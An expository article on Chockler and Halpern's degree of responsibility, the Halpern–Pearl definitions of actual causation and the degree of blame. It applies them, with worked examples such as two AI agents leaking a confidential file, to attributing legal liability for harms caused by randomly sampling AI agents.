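# Chockler and Halpern's Degree of Responsibility and Its Probabilistic Alternatives for Harms Caused by AI Agents

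## Structural models, random agents and liability

The degree of responsibility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an event contributed to an outcome. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed it in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) because a yes-or-no answer about whether something was a cause loses distinctions that people care about. In an 11–0 vote, each voter helped to cause the victory, yet each seems less responsible for it than a winning voter in a 6–5 vote. Chockler and Halpern assume that whoever calculates the number knows all the relevant facts and how the world works.

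That assumption fits AI agents poorly. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that reads files, calls other software and sends messages, often with little supervision. It picks its actions partly at random, so the same request may produce a harmless reply one day and a leaked document the next. After a loss, lawyers and engineers want to know how much each agent contributed to it and who should pay. Some writers would keep the 2004 score but average it over the uncertainty, others would replace it with a probabilistic measure, and some doubt that liability should depend on any degree of causation.

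### A model of a fire

Chockler and Halpern compute degree of responsibility on a structural model, which is a set of variables with equations that fix each variable's value from the others and from outside factors. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces such models with a forest fire. The three variables, each 0 or 1, are L for a lightning strike, MD for an arsonist dropping a match, and FF for the fire. The equation is FF = max(L, MD) if either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, and FF = min(L, MD) if the wood is so wet that it takes both.

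The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The values of L and MD determine the value of FF, but a fire started another way, such as by a volcano, does not make lightning strike or a match drop. Because the equations run in only one direction, they distinguish causes from effects.

Something has to settle L and MD in their turn. Halpern gathers it all into an outside variable U with three parts. U₁ covers whatever makes lightning strike, U₂ covers the arsonist's state of mind, and U₃ records whether one source of fire is enough (1) or the fire needs both (2). The full model is then:

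L = U₁  
MD = U₂  
FF = max(L, MD) if U₃ = 1, and min(L, MD) if U₃ = 2

A context is one complete setting of the outside factors. In the context (1, 1, 1), lightning strikes, the match falls, and either is enough to start the fire. The context (1, 1, 2) is the same except that the fire needs both. If the equations contain no loops, a context determines everything that happens, and anyone can work it out by solving the equations in order.

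Only the inside variables can count as causes. If a modeller treats oxygen as an outside factor, it cannot count as a cause of the fire, and Halpern suggests that the legal distinction between "conditions" and "causes" may be much the same. The choice of variables can therefore decide a dispute before anyone applies a definition of causation. Halpern accepts this, and adds that many disagreements about causes are really about which model fits the world.

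An intervention shows what would have happened otherwise by replacing the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. To model stopping the arsonist, we replace MD = U₂ with MD = 0 and solve the equations again in the same context. The but-for test, which Halpern calls perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort (the law of civil wrongs), applies this operation. An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the act. In *Bostock*, a 2020 employment discrimination case discussed in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*, the US Supreme Court described the test as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

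In the context where the fire needs both sources, removing the match gives FF = min(1, 0) = 0 and the forest survives, so the match is a but-for cause. The same is true of the lightning. In the context where either source is enough, removing the match gives FF = max(1, 0) = 1 and the forest still burns, as it does without the lightning. The but-for test therefore misses both causes, although removing both would have prevented the fire. Halpern and Judea Pearl built their definition of an actual cause to fix this problem. They allow some other facts to change before testing whether the outcome depends on the event, and the degree of responsibility depends on how many must change.

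Halpern keeps the equations deterministic and represents uncertainty by putting a probability on the contexts. He considers making the equations themselves probabilistic, so that lightning would start a fire with probability 0.8, but rejects this because it would complicate the definitions. Much of the disagreement over AI agents stems from this choice.

### Why an agent's action is a random draw

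A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, locate the plainest source of an agent's randomness in the step that picks the next token. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible moves. At temperature 1 the agent looks up the order (score 2.5) with probability 0.637, escalates the case (1.35) with probability 0.202, asks a question (1.0) with probability 0.142 and denies the request (−1.0) with probability 0.019. The probability of a denial rises to 0.079 at temperature 2 and falls to 0.001 at temperature 0.5.

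The software then draws a number u between 0 and 1. Each of the four moves has its own segment of that interval, as long as the move's probability, and the agent makes the move whose segment contains u. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.30 yields a lookup and a draw of 0.99 yields a denial. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. When the text forms an instruction, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model. A different token early on can therefore lead to a different tool call, a different result and a different later history.

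A stochastic policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each situation. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses such a policy to write an agent's run as a structural model. The run is a sequence of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome, and each action is drawn from the policy given the state before it. This is the one sequence the agent produced, out of all those its policy allows.

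All of this is compatible with deterministic equations. The number u normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, which is itself a deterministic algorithm. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, anyone who fixes the state of that generator, together with the model's weights, its input, the settings and the numerical environment, gets the same output every time. A modeller can therefore treat u as one more outside factor. Each action has only a probability until u is drawn, and the value of u then determines which action the agent takes.

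Setting the temperature to 0 replaces the random draw with a rule that the software takes the token with the highest score. Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all, and outputs from hosted models that do accept one still vary at 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

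The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A provider's servers process customers' requests in batches, and, as *LLM-42* (2026) also explains, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they determine which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all thousand answers came out the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test on a smaller model, compared with 26 for the standard software. The problem persists, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes prompts that give one output when run alone and another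 in a batch.

At higher temperatures the same rounding shifts the probabilities themselves. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models, chips and batch sizes and found that the shifts were negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Saying that an agent does something "with probability 0.5" is therefore slightly idealised. The context of a hosted agent's run also has to include other customers' traffic at that moment, which makes the run harder to replay exactly.

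### Causing, scoring, blaming and paying

People use the word "responsible" for several relations, and arguments about AI harms often shift from one to another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses: causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), moral responsibility and legal liability. Causal responsibility in this scheme is causation, and it has no degrees. A person, a storm or an AI system can have it by being a cause of the harm, however minor.

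Chockler and Halpern's score adds degrees to this causal sense. Despite its name, it is not a moral judgment. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. Their example is President Truman, who was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his decision was reprehensible depends on what else he could have done and what would have resulted, which their definitions do not address. The same is true of their "degree of blame", an average of the score over what an agent believed or should have believed.

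Moral blame in the ordinary sense requires more than a causal link. According to Porter and colleagues, the actor must have caused the outcome, been able to choose otherwise, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or standard of care. They hold that AI systems cannot meet these conditions because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Randomness does not obviously change this, because the fact that an agent would have kept a file private on a different draw of u does not mean that it chose to send the file.

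To establish legal liability for negligence, the most commonly used tort in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lay within the scope of the duty. Because causation is only one of these four requirements, a vendor whose agent plainly caused a loss may owe nothing in negligence if the vendor took reasonable care. Product liability, however, can apply without fault.

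A person can also be liable for harm they did not cause. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. The two statements are compatible because somebody's act must have caused the harm, but it need not be the act of the person who pays. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* reports a similar example from English law. A hospital trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool cannot escape a patient's claim by showing that the developer was at fault. It can only try to recover a contribution from the developer afterwards.

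A court can order only a person or an organisation to pay, but the formal measures assign numbers to events, such as the sending of a file, or to the agents that produced them. Using an agent's score to decide what a vendor owes therefore requires a legal rule about who is liable for which agent, and the causal model does not contain one.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, restated the point in July 2026 in a non-binding statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the statement treats AI as a technology without legal personality, which cannot itself be liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both would very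 probably be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

The Law Commission of England and Wales had sounded less confident a year earlier. In a discussion paper, it warned of harms for which no person would be liable, as PPC Land reported in *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* (2025). It also raised the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality, but cautioned that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it (quoted in Legal Cheek, *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025).

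English judges sometimes have to grade causal contribution, with or without a formula. When the injured party was also at fault, the court may reduce the damages, and Pinsent Masons report that the reduction depends on both how serious that fault was and how far it contributed to the harm.

### The leaked file

Suppose two AI agents from different vendors handle the same confidential file. Agent A sends it to an outsider with probability 0.5 and agent B with probability 0.1, independently of each other. The loss is $100,000 whether one agent sends the file or both do.

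As a structural model this is the forest fire again, with random numbers in place of the weather and the arsonist's mood. Let u_A and u_B be the two draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Agent A sends the file if u_A is below 0.5, agent B sends it if u_B is below 0.1, and the loss occurs if at least one of them does. Before either agent acts, there are four possibilities:

| Agent A | Agent B | Probability | Loss |
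|---|---|---|---|
| sends | sends | 0.05 | $100,000 |
| does not send | sends | 0.05 | $100,000 |
| sends | does not send | 0.45 | $100,000 |
| does not send | does not send | 0.45 | none |

The total chance of a loss is 0.55. Two of the possible runs serve as test cases. In run 1 both agents sent the file, and in run 2 only agent B did. The runs were equally likely beforehand, and the file's owner lost the same amount in each. Run 1 has the same structure as the fire with two sufficient sources, so neither agent's sending passes the but-for test, while in run 2 agent B's sending does. Agent A had an even chance of leaking the file in both runs but leaked it only in run 1.

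## How Chockler and Halpern score responsibility without chance

Both agents sent the file in run 1, yet under the but-for test neither agent's action counts as a cause of the loss. Halpern and Pearl begin *Causes and Explanations* with a legal version of the same puzzle. Two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A reaches it first and burns it down, but fire B would have burned it down anyway. Many juries would still call fire A the cause.

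Halpern and Pearl address this by testing for dependence under a contingency, which means first changing some of the other facts or holding them fixed. If fire B had never started, whether the house burned would have depended on fire A. But the same test would also count fire B as a cause, even though it never reached the house, because the outcome would have depended on fire B if fire A had never started. The definition therefore needs a rule about which contingencies to allow, and most of its complexity is in that rule. Halpern and Pearl published the original definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. Chockler and Halpern based their score on the original.

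### The original definition

Take a model M, a context u and an outcome φ, such as the forest burning down. The candidate cause is an event X = x, such as MD = 1 for the dropped match. In the form that Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a way to split the inside variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ for X and w for W, such that
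  - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w prevents φ;
  - (b) setting X to x and W to w leaves φ in place, and this remains true after resetting any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.
- AC3: X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

The setting W = w is the contingency, and AC2(a) applies the but-for test under it. The variables in Z form the path from the cause to the outcome. A contingency can prevent or produce the outcome by itself, so AC2(b) requires that setting W to w does not change whether φ holds as long as X keeps its actual value.

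AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that under the original definition a cause always reduces to a single event, so AC3 matters only for the later versions.

In the forest fire example, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, so FF = max(L, MD). To test whether the lightning is a cause, we put MD in W and set it to 0. If L = 0, the fire does not start, since max(0, 0) = 0, so AC2(a) holds. If L = 1, the fire starts, since max(1, 0) = 1, so AC2(b) holds. The lightning is therefore an actual cause, and so is the match by the same argument.

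### Counting the changes

The lightning became decisive after one other fact changed. In other cases many facts must change, and the degree of responsibility depends on how many. An event scores 0 if it is not a cause and 1/(k + 1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must change from their actual values. A contingency can also hold variables at their actual values, and the 2004 rule does not count these toward k.

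Suppose that eleven people vote, the majority decides, and Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11–0. Changing any single vote would not change the result. But if five voters had chosen Mr. G, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k = 5, and each of the eleven voters scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of Mr. B's six voters is decisive without any changes, so k = 0 and each scores 1. Mr. G's five voters did not help to cause the victory, so they score 0. In a 1,001–0 vote, each voter would score 1/501.

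In the fire example, the lightning and the match likewise score 1/2 each if either alone was enough to start the fire, and 1 each if it took both.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Chockler and Halpern consider a harder case from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy, both perfect shots, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not.

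The simplest model has one variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for the bottle, with BS = max(ST, BT). This is the fire again, so Suzy and Billy score 1/2 each. That seems right if the rocks landed together, but here Billy's rock hit nothing. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a variable SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and a variable BH for Billy's:

SH = ST  
BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and 0 otherwise  
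BS = max(SH, BH)

In the actual context, both children throw, with SH = 1 and BH = 0. Billy's throw matters only if we suppose that Suzy did not throw. The bottle then survives if Billy does not throw either, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws even if we reset BH to its actual value of 0, and the bottle stays whole when SH and BH are both 0. No other contingency satisfies both conditions, so Billy's degree of responsibility is 0.

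Suzy's throw is a cause, but her score depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. One contingency holds BT (Billy throws) at 1 and BH (Billy hits) at 0, their actual values. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle then survives. Nothing else has to change, so k = 0 and she scores 1. But Billy, a perfect shot, would have to throw at an intact bottle and miss. A modeller could exclude this contingency by using a version of the definition, considered by Halpern and Pearl, that admits only "allowable" settings. The smallest remaining contingency is that Billy does not throw, which is one change, so Suzy scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give her 1/2 in their introduction and 1 in the worked example, then explain that the difference comes from this restriction.

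Halpern later replaced the list of allowable settings with a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the situation it leads to is at least as normal as the actual one. The ranking can reflect statistics, moral rules, conventions and legal standards. He admits that this gives the modeller much freedom, since a suitable ranking can make any claim of causation false.

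Halpern also concludes that to show one act was the cause and another was not, the model must include a variable that would have had a different value if the other act had been the cause. In a shooting with two gunmen, this variable might be which side of the body the bullet entered.

### Scoring the leaked file

Let S_A be 1 if AI agent A sends the file and 0 if it does not, and define S_B the same way for AI agent B. The loss occurs if max(S_A, S_B) = 1.

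In run 1 both agents sent the file. The loss would have depended on agent A's sending it only if agent B had not. That requires one change to what happened, so agent A scores 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does agent B.

In run 2, only agent B sent the file. The loss would not have happened if agent B had not sent it, so agent B scores 1. Agent A scores 0. Its sending the file fails AC1 because it never did so, and its not sending the file was not a cause either, because sending it could not have prevented the loss.

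The run 1 scores do not distinguish between the two messages. If the whole loss resulted from the outsider first receiving the file, and the logs show that agent A's message arrived first, run 1 resembles the bottle example. The timestamps serve the same purpose as the bullet's entry wound. A model with variables for arrival would score agent B at 0 and agent A at 1 or 1/2.

None of these calculations uses the probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, which is the score's main attraction for someone investigating an incident. The investigator needs a record of what the agents did and a model of how their acts led to the loss, but not an estimate of how often either agent misbehaves. Halpern and Pearl describe their notion of cause as retrospective, meaning that it concerns whether this event caused that one, given all the relevant information about what took place. The score also identifies two causes in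 run 1, where the but-for test identifies none, and it still distinguishes run 1 from run 2. When the facts are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern use the degree of blame.

Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to check a system's fault tolerance. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a score of 1 is critical to the outcome, so a fault-tolerant system should have no such component. Suppose a program must satisfy a certain condition at some point, and it does so in three states. Each state scores 1/3, which means the program would still meet the requirement if the condition failed to hold in any two of them.

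### What the score leaves out

The score measures how close an event came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. If Mr. B wins an election 1–0, his only voter scores 1, and so does each of his hundred voters if he wins 100–99. Each of those hundred could fairly object that 99 other people did the same. Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value, from game theory, as a possible way to tell these cases apart.

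The size of a contribution does not enter the score either. In their example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses under 1,000 pounds of garbage, of which one person left 900 and another left 100. Chockler and Halpern say that both people score 1/2, although intuition suggests that the one who dumped more is more responsible. They propose giving each variable a weight and replacing the score with

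wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X))

where wt(X) is the weight of the event's own variable and wt(W) is the smallest total weight of other variables that must change. If every weight is 1, this is the original score.

The example does not quite work. Either load alone would have left the porch standing, so each person is a but-for cause and should score 1 by Chockler and Halpern's own definition. Nothing else has to change, so wt(W) is 0 and the weighted formula also gives both people 1 (900/900 and 100/100). On a weaker porch that either load alone would have brought down, the unweighted score is 1/2 each, while the weighted scores are 900/1,000 = 0.9 and 100/1,000 = 0.1. Weighting therefore distinguishes large from small contributions when each was enough by itself, but not when both were needed to cause the harm.

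Halpern has since called the definition naive, including in a section heading of his 2016 book, *Actual Causality*. His 2014 paper describes two voters who both choose Mr. B, one controlling a block of 8 votes and the other a block of 3. If blocks cannot be split, the voter with 8 votes scores 1 and the voter with 3 scores 0. If blocks can be split, the voter with 3 scores 1/2, because a 4–4 split of the larger block would make the smaller one decisive. The score would still be 1/2 if the smaller block had one vote and the larger had 1,000.

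Halpern considers several changes:

- The score could fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ, when more changes are needed.
- Weights could lower the smaller voter's score. But if a third voter casts 10 votes for Mr. G, Mr. B needs both the 8 and the 3, and many people would then accept a score of 1 for each of his supporters.
- The score could depend on how many different changes make an event decisive. The larger voter can alter the block in eight ways, of which three (splits of 3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter would score 3/8.

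He does not choose among them, and says that legal applications may have requirements of their own.

The scores also depend on how the modeller divides the world into variables. Chockler and Halpern show that voter 1's score in the 11–0 vote rises from 1/6 to 1/2 if a single variable represents the other ten voters, because one change to that variable can switch five votes. Similarly, if eleven AI agents voted unanimously to release a file, one vendor's agent would score 1/6 if the investigator listed the other ten agents separately and 1/2 if the investigator grouped them together. Chockler and Halpern suggest that suitable weights would fix this case, but the modeller has to notice the problem first.

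### Scores are not shares

If each vendor paid its agent's score multiplied by the loss, the payments would add up to more or less than the loss in most cases. They would equal the loss for the leaked file, where the vendors would pay $50,000 each in run 1 and agent B's vendor would pay $100,000 in run 2.

| Case | Individual scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 for each of 11 voters | 11/6 |
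| 6–5 vote | 1 for each of 6 voters | 6 |
| Fire that needs both sources | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Fire that needs either source | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Suzy and Billy, if Billy cannot miss | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 |
| Leaked file, run 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Leaked file, run 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The formula scores each event separately, so the scores for one loss need not add up to 1. Halpern warns that the degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1 but "does not act like probability at all". If n acts are each enough to cause a loss, the other n − 1 must be absent before any one of them becomes decisive. Each then scores 1/n, and the total is 1, as in run 1. If the loss needs all n acts, each scores 1 and the total is n. Had both agents' messages been necessary, say because each contained half of a password, the vendors would have owed $200,000 under the formula for a $100,000 loss. In the version of the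 rock-throwing case where Suzy scores 1/2, the bottle's owner would recover only half its value.

Dividing each score by the total would make the shares sum to 1, but it would discard information, because the lightning and the match would each get 1/2 whether the fire needed one source or both.

Chockler and Halpern do not offer the score as a rule for payment. In their example, the bottle is worth $100 and belongs to Ned. Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit it at the same time and break it, and either rock alone would have been enough. Suzy and Billy score 1/2 each, but that does not mean each owes $50. Under a standard principle of American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury. If Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy under joint and several liability.

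### Halpern's 2015 definition

The original definition sometimes counts an event as a cause when it seems not to be one, and the event then gets a positive score. In an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C, acting alone, fires another. In fact, A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. Those are two changes to what happened, so A scores 1/3.

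The 2005 revision removes this result by strengthening AC2(b), which now requires the outcome to occur even when only some of the variables in W move to their new values and the rest stay as they were. If C does not shoot and B still holds fire, the prisoner lives, so A's loading fails the test.

An example by Jonathan Livengood remains a problem for both versions. In a three-candidate election, the winner gets 17 votes, the runner-up two, and the third candidate none. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of the runner-up's voters could have forced a tie by doing the same. That voter's actual vote therefore counts as a cause of the winner's victory. Under the 1/(k + 1) rule, the voter scores 1/9, while the winner's supporters each score 1/8.

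Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, removes such results by no longer allowing a contingency to change any facts. It may only hold them at their actual values. AC1 and AC3 keep their wording, and AC2 becomes:

- AC2 (modified): There is a set W of variables and a value x′ for X such that setting X to x′, while holding W at its actual values, prevents φ.

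The old AC2(b) is no longer needed, because if X and W both have their actual values, nothing has changed and the outcome still occurs. As in the 2005 version, a cause may consist of several events together, and AC3 excludes any that are unnecessary.

Every but-for cause is still a cause. Suzy's throw is also a cause, because the bottle would survive without it if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle's fate doesn't depend on it whichever other facts we hold fixed. A's loading of the gun and the votes for the runner-up no longer count as causes.

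When either the lightning or the match was enough to start the fire, however, neither is a cause on its own under the new definition. The forest survives only if both are absent, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". He argues that people often mean this when they say "cause". He also proves that any part of a cause under this definition is also a cause under both older ones.

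In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause under every version of the definition. If it took 50, each company is a cause under the older definitions, while under the new one the two together are a cause. If it took 80, only company A is a cause under the new definition, because its 100 kilograms would have killed the fish whatever company B did. Under the older definitions, company B is also a cause if company A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could have dumped only 0 or 100. Halpern notes that company B would typically count as a contributing cause in law, and he suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may handle the case better than a yes-or-no definition.

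The 2004 score could not carry over unchanged. As *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) explains, it relied on the original definition and so assumed that a cause was always a single event. Halpern's book adapts it to the later definitions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe the adapted score as depending on the size of the cause and the size of its contingency. Under the 2015 definition an event that is part of a cause scores

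1 / (number of events in the cause + number of variables held fixed)

using whichever cause and contingency give the smallest total. In the 11–0 vote, the smallest group whose votes could have reversed the result has six members and requires nothing to be held fixed, so each voter still scores 1/6. The two sources of fire score 1/2 each if either was enough. For the leaked file, run 1 gives 1/2 to each agent, and run 2 gives 1 to agent B and 0 to agent A, as before.

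Suzy's score changes to 1/2. Her throw is a cause by itself, but one variable, BH, has to stay fixed. The 2004 rule did not count variables held at their actual values, so she could score 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) makes a similar change by defining k as the size of the whole set W.

The new definition still requires judgments about what is normal. Suppose an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. Either the antidote or the assassin's change of heart would have been enough for the victim to survive, so the equations match those of the fire that needs only one source. This makes the antidote part of a cause of the victim's survival, with a score of 1/2, although most people would say it did nothing. Halpern excludes the antidote by ranking a world with poison and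 no antidote as no more normal than the actual one.

In their review of *Actual Causality*, Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour raise an objection that bears directly on teams of AI agents. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder. They all shoot at once, and each shot is enough to kill. If the leader had done nothing, nobody would have shot, so the leader is a but-for cause. Under the 2015 definition, a follower is not even part of a cause. With the leader's act held fixed, the victim dies whatever the follower does, and adding the follower to the leader's act violates AC3. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. They report that Halpern endorses it for this causal structure, and they accept it for machines, where a mechanic would replace the part that made the others fail.

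The same structure arises if an orchestrating agent sends a confidential file and also instructs a sub-agent to send it, and the sub-agent always obeys. The 2015 definition gives the orchestrator a score of 1 and the sub-agent 0. The original definition gives the sub-agent 1/2, because its message would have been decisive if it had gone out without the orchestrator's.

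## The first view: keep the score and average it over the uncertainty

Halpern handles chance without changing the definition of a cause or the score. His method, which Rosenberg and Glymour quote from *Actual Causality*, converts a model with random equations into a probability distribution over models with deterministic equations. It then applies the usual definition to each deterministic model and uses the probabilities only at the end, to add up or average the results.

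Suppose that lightning starts a forest fire with probability 0.8. A modeller can make this random equation deterministic by adding an outside variable for the state of the wood. With probability 0.8 the wood is dry and FF = L, and with probability 0.2 it is too wet to burn and FF = 0. Lightning that strikes dry wood is a cause of the fire with a score of 1, while a strike on wet wood starts no fire. The chance that a strike causes a fire is therefore 0.8, and the modeller doesn't have to define what it means for lightning to be 80 percent of a cause. For an AI agent, the random number u plays the same role as the state of the wood.

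The 0.8 has to describe what lightning would do if it struck, which can differ from how often fires accompany lightning. Halpern's example, again as Rosenberg and Glymour quote it, is a barometer. Rain is likely when the needle points low, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. He therefore reads "Suzy's rock hits with probability 0.9" as a statement about what happens if something makes her throw. Rosenberg and Glymour find this puzzling, because for Suzy the two readings give the same number. The numbers would differ if, for example, she threw only on calm days, since her record would then overstate her chances on a windy one. A language model's softmax probabilities fit Halpern's reading well, because they depend on the text in the model's context, regardless of who put it there.

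Halpern allows the probabilities to come from an agreed source such as a coin toss, from statistics, or from somebody's beliefs, and the arithmetic is the same in each case. The model outputs the probability of a single token. For a whole action, such as sending a file, a vendor would usually have to run the agent many times and count how often it takes that action.

A probability distribution over contexts gives two numbers, the probability of causation and the expected degree of responsibility. Halpern imagines someone who cannot tell which of three contexts led to the forest fire and gives each a probability of 1/3. In (1, 0, 1) lightning struck and nobody dropped a match. In (1, 1, 1) lightning struck and someone dropped a match, and either was enough to start the fire. In (1, 1, 2) both happened and the fire needed both. The match is a cause in two of the three contexts, so its probability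 of causation is 2/3. Its degrees of responsibility in the three are 0, 1/2 and 1, so the expected degree is 1/2. The probability of causation measures only how likely the match is to have contributed, while the expected degree of responsibility also depends on how close the match came to being decisive.

### The degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame from the point of view of someone about to act. Let K be the set of situations that this person considers possible, each consisting of a model M and a context u, and let Pr be the probability the person gives to each. The degree of blame of setting X to x for an outcome φ is

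Σ dr((M with X set to x, u), X = x, φ) × Pr(M, u)

where the sum runs over all situations in K and dr is the degree of responsibility. In words, we take each situation, make the person perform the action in it, work out the action's score, and weight that score by the situation's probability.

In one of their examples, Suzy is about to throw her rock and considers four situations equally likely:

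- Billy has already thrown and the bottle is in pieces. Her throw cannot be a cause, so it scores 0.
- Billy throws extra hard and the two rocks land together. Her throw scores 1/2.
- Her rock lands before Billy's. Her throw scores 1, or 1/2 if the modeller does not allow Billy to miss.
- Billy does not throw. Her throw scores 1.

Her degree of blame is 5/8, or 1/2 if Billy cannot miss.

The difference between blame and responsibility is clearer in a firing squad example that Chockler and Halpern credit to Tim Williamson. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has a live bullet, the other nine have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle has the bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But before shooting, each marksman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullet, so each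 has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The marksmen's beliefs do not have to be accurate. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet has a blame of 1 and a responsibility of 0, and these values are reversed for one who has it but is certain that he doesn't. Halpern accepts that this makes blame subjective. Blame also changes with new evidence. A marksman who learns that two of his colleagues had blanks has a blame of 1/8, and if he finds out who had the live bullet, his blame becomes equal to his responsibility.

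The step of making the person perform the action is easy to miss, and it can change the result. In the forest fire with three possible contexts, Halpern calls the match's expected score of 1/2 its degree of blame. But his formal definition requires the arsonist to drop a match even in the context (1, 0, 1), where nobody otherwise drops one. The fire would then have two sufficient sources, so the match would score 1/2 in that context instead of 0, and the blame for dropping it would be (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

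Both numbers are useful, since 2/3 applies to someone who drops a match and 1/2 to someone who may or may not have dropped one. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) defines the degree of blame as the plain average, without first intervening to make the agent perform the action. Clearer names would be "blame for an act" for the 2004 quantity and "expected responsibility" for the plain average.

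### Whose beliefs, and at what time

A doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The treatment has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death. How much the doctor is to blame depends on which beliefs go into the formula, and Chockler and Halpern distinguish three possibilities.

The doctor may not have known about the side effect. In that case, the degree of blame is 0 under the doctor's actual beliefs before the treatment, because they ruled out any situation in which the drug would kill the patient. A lawyer could argue that the medical literature documents the side effect well and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high under the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. It is also higher under the doctor's beliefs after the death, which will give more weight to the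 drug as a possible cause. Chockler and Halpern cite Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* to show that different legal theories have treated each of these three states of belief as relevant.

Halpern suggests that actual beliefs matter for intent, and that the beliefs a person should have had may be more appropriate for liability. He adds that actual beliefs can be hard to establish, because companies and defendants sometimes delete emails to hide what they knew. The formula works with any of these beliefs.

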